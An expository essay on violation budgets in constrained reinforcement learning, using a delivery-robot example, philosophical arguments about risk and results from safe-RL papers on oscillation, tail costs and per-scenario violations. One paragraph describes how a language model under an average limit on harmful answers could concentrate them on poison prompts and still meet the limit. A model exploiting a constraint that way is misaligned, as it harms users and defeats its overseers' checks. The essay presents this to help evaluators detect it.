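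Small risks soon become near certainties. A robot that breaks the rule on 5% of runs has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% of breaking it at least once in 100 independent runs. To keep the risk over all 100 runs at 5%, it would have to limit the risk on each run to about 1 in 1,950. For a fleet that makes a million runs, the figure would be about 1 in 19.5 million. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, makes a related objection to ignoring small probabilities: over many choices, the policy can amount to accepting a very large probability of an extreme loss.)

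Huemer argues that applying the threshold to a whole series of actions, instead of to each one, would prohibit practically any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they would still almost certainly punish someone innocent. It is also unclear whose risks belong to the series. If each juror's own past verdicts count, members of the same jury may need different standards of proof. Likewise, if each robot's own past risks count, a robot with three years of service would have to be more careful than a new one. If the whole fleet's risks count, every robot would have to slow down because the company had bought more of them.

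The strict view can most naturally be defended by forbidding only intended violations, not foreseen ones. This distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, which some philosophers use to explain why bombing civilians to frighten an enemy is worse than bombing a factory while foreseeing civilian deaths. Under this version of the view, a robot that skids would not violate the rule, however often it skids. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. This is less of a problem for a robot with an explicit policy, because an engineer can check whether the policy gives "enter" a positive probability.

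Huemer has a more serious objection. The pilot who bombs the civilians could say, "I didn't intend to harm innocent people. If everyone in the city had turned out to be a soldier, my plan would have worked just as well." The same excuse is available for the delivery robot, because its policy takes the shortcut to shorten the route, and the shortcut would be worth just as much if the alarm were off. Nobody should accept the excuse in either case. The obvious answer is that the pilot had good reason to think the people he bombed were innocent, and the robot had good reason to think the alarm was on when it entered. But we then have to say how good the reason must be, which brings back the probability p and the three options.

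Huemer concludes that it is better to give every consideration a finite weight. If a certain violation has weight W, a probability p of violation has weight p × W. The weight then rises smoothly with the probability, but an expected fine is calculated the same way. Defenders of the strict view can use this formula to avoid the problem of risk only if they give up the claim that no benefit can outweigh a violation.

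The price could be very high, though. With a fine of 1,000, the robot would never enter the corridor on purpose, because the most it can gain is 30. It could still drive past with a 1 in 10,000 risk of skidding in, since the expected fine would be only 0.1. By Cooter's test, such a fine acts as a sanction against deliberate entry, because moderate changes to it would not affect whether the robot enters on purpose. It would stop acting as a sanction if the robot could ever gain 2,000 by entering.

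### What one person may object to

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold against Jackson and Smith. They argue that the threshold avoids the implausible dilemmas if the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Risks to different people then need not be added together, because no single person bears the total.

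In the corridor example, this makes the 99.4% less alarming in some buildings than in others. If a different person is in the corridor on each of the 100 runs, each faces a 5% risk, and nobody has a stronger objection than anyone else. If the same cleaner is there every time, that cleaner faces the full 99.4%. Anyone there on an urgent run can object, however rare such runs are.

This is a good reason to limit the risk to each person. It doesn't support the strict view, because it tolerates a deliberate violation as long as the risk is spread thinly enough. Huemer uses this feature to attack a similar position, on which no individual may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated. A soldier can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

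| Tactic | What it risks | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|
| shoot one man | a 10.1% chance that he is innocent | 10.1% |
| bomb a building with 500 people | a 10% chance that all of them are innocent | 10% |
| destroy one of ten cities, picked at random | certain death for a million innocent people | 10% |

The position forbids only the first tactic, although it is clearly the least bad.

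A robot can exploit the same gap in a building with 20 corridors, one worker in each, and a rule against entering any of them during an alarm. On every run with an alarm, the robot picks a corridor at random and drives through it. Each worker faces a 5% risk on such a run, but the robot breaks the rule every time. A designer who limits the risk to each person must therefore also limit violations, at least when the agent can choose its victims at random.

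### Violations by choice and violations by wheel slip

Two robots might both end up in the corridor during an alarm on 5% of runs. One drives in whenever the gain is high enough. The other does everything it can to stay out, but its wheels sometimes slip. Both have an expected cost of 0.05, so neither a budget on expected cost nor a count of violations distinguishes them.

If an engineer raises the fine from 9 to 11 and recomputes both robots' policies, the first robot enters less often, while the second still slips on 5% of runs. So an engineer who cannot read a policy can still look for chosen violations by changing the fine and checking whether the violation rate changes.

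An engineer who knows the model can measure choice directly. Let m(s) be the unavoidable violation probability from state s, and m(s, a) the lowest violation probability still achievable after taking action a there. The difference

excess(s, a) = m(s, a) − m(s)

is the risk that the agent adds by taking a instead of the safest action. It is never negative. If runs eventually end, then

violation probability = m(start) + expected sum of the excesses over the run.

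This is because m(s, a) is the average value of m in the next state, so the expected excess at each step is the expected change in m over that step. These changes add up to the final value of m minus its starting value. The final value is 1 if the run broke the rule and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a stretch of wet floor gives a 2% risk of sliding into the corridor at low speed and a 10% risk at high speed. Driving slowly then has an excess of 0 and driving fast has an excess of 0.08, whether or not the robot slides on that run. The robot that slips despite taking the lowest-risk option has a total excess of 0, and the robot that enters on purpose has an excess of 0.05.

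An overall budget also lets the robot offset safety improvements with more deliberate violations, which a limit on excess prevents. Suppose that new tires reduce the unavoidable violation probability from 5% to 2%. Under a budget of 0.05, the robot can use the spare 0.03 to enter on purpose on about three in four urgent runs, so the people in the corridor gain nothing from the better tires, whereas under a limit on excess they get the whole benefit.

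The strict view corresponds to an excess limit of zero. The agent may then choose only among the safest actions in each state, using reward to break ties.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) uses a related comparison to filter actions while an agent learns. The filter, called a shield, computes the risk of each action and blocks those that are too dangerous relative to the safest one available. It compares risks by ratio rather than by difference. If the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, the robot on the wet floor may take an action with a 4% risk but not one with a 10% risk. The delivery robot would always have to wait, because waiting carries no risk and twice zero is still zero. On ice, where a 30% risk is unavoidable, the shield would allow a 60% risk, while an excess limit of 0.05 would allow only 35%. A shield therefore blocks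 violations of convenience when a risk-free action exists, but it may permit large chosen risks when every action is dangerous.

### The robot that stays parked

The robot with slipping wheels did everything it could to stay out of the corridor while driving, but it could have stayed at its charging station. If staying there is always possible and safe, the unavoidable violation probability is zero, and every skid results from a choice to drive. An excess limit of zero would then keep the robot parked forever. This is Huemer's first option again, in which a ban on all risk forbids nearly everything.

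The obvious repair is to compare each policy with the safest one that still does the job. Suppose the risk of a violation is 0 for a parked robot, 0.1% for one that delivers slowly and 1% for one that delivers fast. Slow delivery has an excess risk of 0.1% compared with staying parked, but none compared with the safest way of delivering. Fast delivery has an excess risk of 0.9% on the second comparison. People usually judge drivers this way too. They blame a driver for speeding but don't accuse a careful driver of planning a crash by choosing to drive.

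But the repair gives a lot of power to whoever defines the job. If the job is to deliver within ten minutes and the alarm lasts for twenty, even the safest way to do the job includes entering the corridor, so the violation counts as unavoidable. An engineer could make any planned violation count as unavoidable by tightening the deadline. The definition of the job therefore needs the same scrutiny as the size of the budget, and it should come from someone entitled to decide that deliveries are worth some risk to people in the corridor.

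The strict view has no precise answer for risks in between, such as a shortcut with a 20% chance of a skid. The delivery robot is an easier case because it can follow the rule and still complete the delivery by waiting. Its entries therefore count as chosen whether we compare it with a parked robot or a working one.

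## What trained agents do with a violation budget

So far we have calculated the delivery robot's policies exactly, with every probability known. Most agents with a violation budget have to learn by trial and error, and they may not learn the best policy within the budget. They may never settle on the right odds for the coin, and they may break the rule on runs where doing so gains nothing.

### Why training circles the best policy

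The most common method is Lagrangian training, also known as primal-dual training. The learner keeps a current policy and a current fine per violation, and alternates between two updates:

1. Change the policy so that it earns more reward after fines.
2. Raise the fine if the policy's expected cost is above the budget, and lower it if the cost is below.

With a step size η, the second update is

new fine = max(0, old fine + η × (expected cost − budget)).

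Suppose the delivery robot trains this way with a budget of 0.05 and η = 1, and that the first update always finds a best policy for the current fine. When the fine is just below 10, the best policy is the bold one, which has a violation probability of 0.10, so the fine rises by 0.05. When the fine is just above 10, the best policy is the cautious one, which has a violation probability of 0.04, so the fine falls by 0.01. The fine soon hovers around 10, the right value, but the policy keeps switching, with one bold round for every five cautious ones. Since both policies and all their mixtures score the same at a fine of 10, nothing makes the learner settle on the right mixture.

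The robot uses the bold policy in one round out of six, which is its share in the optimal mixture. The two match because the fine can stay near 10 only if its rises and falls cancel, which requires the violation probability to average 0.05 over the rounds.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates an even smaller problem, with one state and two actions. The first action loses 1 unit of reward, and the agent must take it with probability at least 1/2, so the best probability is exactly 1/2. The policy and the fine both change in small steps, but at different speeds. If the fine changes more slowly, the policy reaches an extreme before the fine has changed enough to reverse it, and the agent keeps swinging between always and never taking the first action. If the policy changes more slowly, the fine adjusts to every departure from 1/2, and the probability settles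 there after some oscillation. Szepesvári writes that nearly all papers that train constrained agents at two speeds make the fine the slow one, which "just cannot work".

### Guarantees for an average over training

The usual guarantee for Lagrangian training therefore covers the policies from a training run as a group. The engineer stores them all and draws one at random whenever the agent needs a policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may exceed it by a wide margin. Engineers normally deploy the final policy. For the delivery robot, that could be the bold policy, which breaks the rule twice as often as the budget allows.

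Even a guarantee of "zero violation" can apply to a mixture of policies. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, plan with a slightly reduced budget and prove that, with high probability, the policy they return stays within the original budget. That policy is a mixture of the policies from many rounds of Lagrangian updates. The guarantee also needs more data than a guarantee that allows small violations. The number of learning episodes grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the amount by which the safest policy stays under the budget. For the delivery robot, ζ is 0.05, so this factor alone is 400.

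Averaging can also hide violations that happen during training. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, compare two ways of adding them up. Let gₖ be the expected cost of the policy in round k minus the budget. Then

weak total = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …,

strong total = max(g₁, 0) + max(g₂, 0) + max(g₃, 0) + ….

In the weak total, overly safe rounds offset unsafe ones. One bold round and five cautious rounds of the delivery robot give 0.05 − 5 × 0.01 = 0, so if the robot repeats this pattern for 6,000 rounds, the weak total is still 0, while the strong total is 50. Müller and colleagues object that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in this one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call the weak total soft violation and the strong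 total hard violation, and note that the hard total can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the soft total is zero.

Müller and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because otherwise almost any policy would have met it. The standard method kept exceeding the limit throughout training. Changing the learning rate affected how fast the policy swung but not how far. The standard method even did better than theirs on the weak total, although theirs had mostly stopped violating the constraint.

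Both totals are calculated from the expected cost of each policy, not from individual runs. A robot that used the optimal mixture from the first round would have a strong total of zero but would still break the rule on 5% of its runs.

### Final policies that approach the budget

A common remedy for the oscillation is to give the agent a small bonus for randomness. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure that is highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus there is only one best policy for each fine, and it changes smoothly as the fine changes. For a single choice between entering and waiting, the best probability of entering is

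1 / (1 + exp((fine − gain) / τ)).

With τ = 1 and a budget of 0.05, the delivery robot's fine settles at about 11.7. The robot then enters on nearly every urgent run, on 16% of busy runs and on about one ordinary run in 2,000. It gains 1.298, compared with 1.3 for the best policy. A smaller τ brings the robot's policy closer to the best one but makes it more sensitive to the fine, so training has to take smaller steps.

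Müller and colleagues add this bonus and a term that keeps the fine from growing too large. They prove that the final policy approaches the best policy that stays within the limits, for any number of constraints. The strong total grows no faster than K^0.93 over K episodes, so the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size shrinks to zero. It may shrink very slowly, since halving the upper bound on that share takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The method did better than the bound in their simulations, with settings they chose by experiment.

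Methods from 2026 have stronger guarantees. To get within ε of both the best reward and the limits, the updates Müller and colleagues need grow as 1/ε^10, while those for the fastest single-loop method in Lu and colleagues' *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* grow as about 1/ε^3.5. For ε = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, that is ten billion updates against about 3,200. The settings differ somewhat, because Müller and colleagues study runs of fixed length and Lu and colleagues study discounted ones. On a problem with two actions, the standard method oscillated, while the new one converged to the best policy.

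The same group had earlier used a different remedy in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026). An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared difference between cost and budget, which breaks the tie between policies at the correct Lagrange multiplier. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, 2026) extends guarantees for the final policy to agents that must explore an unknown environment with too many states to list. In a synthetic test, the method was stable with a regularizing term and oscillated more without it.

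### Testing a different policy from the trained one

Even when training produces a randomized policy, evaluators often test a deterministic version of it. In continuous control, a policy usually draws each action from a bell curve, and evaluators often use the curve's mean instead. The mean can be a bad action even if most draws are good. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the mean action would drive it straight into the obstacle. When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, evaluators usually use the most probable one. For the delivery robot, that means waiting on every busy run, which lowers its violation probability from 5% to 4%.

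Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, tested both versions of each policy. Their learners choose one plan per mission in a wargame simulator. A mission counts as a violation if it loses a crewed aircraft, brings one back with too little fuel or sends one through closed airspace. The constrained learners had a limit of 5%. These are the violations in 3,000 test missions:

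| Learner | Most probable plan | Plan drawn from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 174 |
| CPO | 50 | 153 |
| FOCOPS | 12 | 87 |

PPO-Lagrangian has a violation rate of 0.4% in the first test and 5.8% in the second. The constraint applies to the policy with its randomness, so the second rate determines compliance, and it is above the limit. Some of this randomness is unplanned. Bagci and colleagues say that the constrained learners had not converged after 8,000 training missions, and that some of the violations come from leftover exploration.

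### Rare runs with very high costs

A policy can meet its budget on average and still do very badly on a few runs. One measure of this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of runs does not exceed, then for the worst share α

CVaR = (1/α) × the integral of F⁻¹(u) from u = 1 − α to 1.

With 100 runs and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the ten highest-cost runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR is 100.

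When each run's total cost is either 0 or 1, CVaR adds no information beyond the violation probability. If that probability is p, the CVaR is p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. The delivery robot's CVaR is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, whether it enters mostly on urgent runs or on 5% of runs of every type. CVaR becomes informative when costs accumulate within a run, but even then it only measures how bad the worst runs are and doesn't identify which situations lead to them.

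Tetteh and Fleming measured how agents trained with five standard algorithms use a violation budget on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark with simulated robots. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a budget of 25. Each kind of violation adds 1 to the cost of the step in which it happens. SAC-, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian adjust a penalty for violations during training, while CPO and FOCOPS are designed to keep each policy update within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming tested the final policy of each training run on 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over one to four training runs. The last column follows from the two before it.

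| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
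| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows the mean cost is also over the budget, so those policies fail the usual test on average cost too. Only CPO on PointGoal1 stays within the budget on average but exceeds it in the tail. Its mean cost is 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 139 and the rest only about 6. Its return was just 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms, so its violations did not bring it a high return.

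These tails can't come from random action choices, because Tetteh and Fleming tested every policy using its mean action. The same deterministic policy did well in some layouts and badly in others.

Thirty-eight training runs then tested four families of stricter methods for bringing the tail within the budget. One family gave the agent a running balance of its remaining budget, and another penalized the predicted tail cost of each action. None of the policies that could be compared on PointGoal1 brought the cost of the worst tenth below 25. As the penalties grew, return fell toward zero while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

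Robots that had to run within a speed limit did better. Here are the results for SAC-Lagrangian and for OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, which applies a fixed penalty to predicted tail cost. "Worst" is again the mean cost of the worst tenth.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | mean cost | worst | SAC-Lagrangian: return | mean cost | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
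| Hopper (running) | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

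Tail control on the running tasks does not require the new method. SAC-Lagrangian also reduced the worst tenth on HalfCheetah to zero when it trained with a budget of 10 instead of 25, though this was a single training run and the return was only 1,693.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when safe episodes with a high return are common. All of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes were within the budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some of its safe episodes also had a high return, but only 7% of its episodes were safe. The explanation is plausible but hard to separate from other differences between the tasks, since at least one method controlled the tail on each running task and none did on any navigation task.

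### Training against extreme costs

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that a policy can meet an average limit and still exceed it on many runs. They replace the limit on the mean with a limit on a high quantile. If the 95th percentile of cost is within the budget, then at least 95% of runs are. High quantiles are difficult to estimate because extreme runs are rare, so they fit a curve from extreme value theory, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the costs above the mean. In training, the constraint becomes

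expected cost + estimated distance from the mean to the high quantile ≤ budget.

With a budget of 25 and an estimated distance of 15, the expected cost may be at most 10. The method therefore tightens the ordinary budget by an amount that depends on how long the tail is.

In tests on the PointGoal1 task with six training runs per method, the average cost of Gao and colleagues' method quickly fell below the limit of 25 and stayed there, while CPO exceeded the limit. Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violation, but their main learning curves plot average cost, so they don't show whether the worst runs stayed within the budget.

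### Within the budget on average, far over it in one scenario

Bagci and colleagues looked at where violations fall as well as how large they are. They trained each learner on five equally common scenarios and tested it on 200 new missions in each. Standing down was always possible and never broke a rule.

One example has two equally likely situations, A and B. A cautious plan earns 0.8 in either situation and never breaks a rule in A, but it breaks one 10% of the time in B. Deferring earns 0.3 and never breaks a rule. If violations are limited to 5% on average, the best policy uses the cautious plan in both situations, so every violation happens in B. If the 5% limit applies to each situation separately, the agent can't always use the cautious plan in B. It could flip a fair coin there to choose between that plan and deferring, which would lower the average reward from 0.8 to 0.675.

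Two of the trained policies showed this pattern. One, from a version of PPO-Lagrangian that could not route the main strike group through closed airspace, broke a rule in 3.9% of missions when it used its most probable plan. All of these violations were in one scenario, where the rate was 19.5%, almost four times the 5% limit. The other, a CPO policy, broke a rule in 3.4% of missions overall and 17.0% in its worst scenario. Because the limit applied to the average across five equally common scenarios, it would have allowed a rate of up to 25% in one of them.

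For each of these two algorithms, another training run stayed within 5% in every scenario, so where the violations fell depended on the run and should not be read as a plan to sacrifice one scenario. The learners also had not converged, and the fine in both versions of PPO-Lagrangian was still rising when training ended.

Bagci and colleagues' own method, HardNet-PPO, lets the agent choose only plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough in the current situation. Its violation rate was at most 3% in every scenario, whether they tested the most probable plan or drew plans from the policy. Despite this stricter limit, its reward was about the same as that of PPO-Lagrangian, the best constrained alternative (0.574 against 0.581).

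The same arithmetic would apply to a language model whose training limits the average rate of harmful answers across prompts. Suppose the limit is 1% and one prompt in 200 is about poisons. The model could answer every such prompt harmfully and use only half of its budget. An evaluator would have to measure the rate separately for each kind of prompt to detect this pattern.

### Telling planned violations from mistakes

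A poorly trained robot's mistakes can produce the same violation probability and CVaR as the delivery robot's planned entries, just as skids can.

Comparing the returns of safe and unsafe episodes gives a first clue. Tetteh and Fleming did one training run of OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 for each of several numbers of hazards, and reported the average return both overall and for safe episodes. The return of unsafe episodes follows from these figures:

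| Hazards | Safe episodes | Return when safe | Return when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28.0 | about 27 |
| 4 | 62% | 27.4 | about 27 |
| 8 | 34% | 27.7 | about 26 |
| 16 | 63% | 4.9 | about 10 |

With up to eight hazards, the robot earned no more in unsafe episodes than in safe ones, which looks more like clumsiness than a trade. With sixteen it earned about twice as much in unsafe episodes. Perhaps the violations paid off there, or perhaps the robot stayed safe mainly when it hardly moved. (With two hazards the robot earned nothing, safe or not.)

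This comparison can mislead because layouts differ in difficulty. In a crowded layout, a robot may gain by cutting through a hazard and still earn less than it does in an easy layout. A better measurement compares two actions in the same situation:

1. Save the state of the simulator shortly before a violation.
2. Restart from that state many times with the agent's own policy, and many times with the best safer alternative available.
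3. Divide the difference in reward by the difference in violation probability, and compare the result with the fine at the end of training.

If the violation probability is the same under the agent's policy and the alternative, the agent could not have avoided the risk. If the agent added risk and its gain per unit of risk is at least the fine, the violation fits deliberate use of the budget. A smaller or negative gain points to poor learning. By this test, all of the delivery robot's entries fit deliberate use. A good alternative is hard to find, and a mistake looks profitable when compared with an even worse policy. An engineer could train a second agent only to avoid violations while still completing the task, and use its policy as the alternative.

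The planning study allows a rough version of this test. In the scenario where the PPO-Lagrangian variant had its 19.5% violation rate, other learners found a plan that earned a reward of about 0.71 and broke no rule in 200 missions. The variant's violations there were losses of crewed aircraft, which also reduce the reward, so they look like a failure to find the better plan. In another scenario, unconstrained PPO flew through closed airspace on every test mission and earned about 0.035 more than HardNet-PPO did on open routes. Those violations did increase the reward, although that learner had no violation budget.

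Raising the penalty is a second way to check whether violations are mistakes, as it was for the robot that skids. Under heavier penalties, the navigation robots in Tetteh and Fleming's stricter experiments lost almost all of their return and still had very high-cost episodes. An agent that breaks rules only for gain would not keep breaking them for so little return, so most of those violations were probably mistakes.

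Zero violations can also be a sign of poor learning. Bagci and colleagues calculate that a learner needs 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan breaks a rule at most 5% of the time. A learner that backs off after early violations may never complete those trials. In two scenarios where safe and effective plans existed, constrained learners mostly chose not to launch the mission. Not launching breaks no rule, so the absence of violations cannot show whether a safe plan was impossible or the learner failed to find one.
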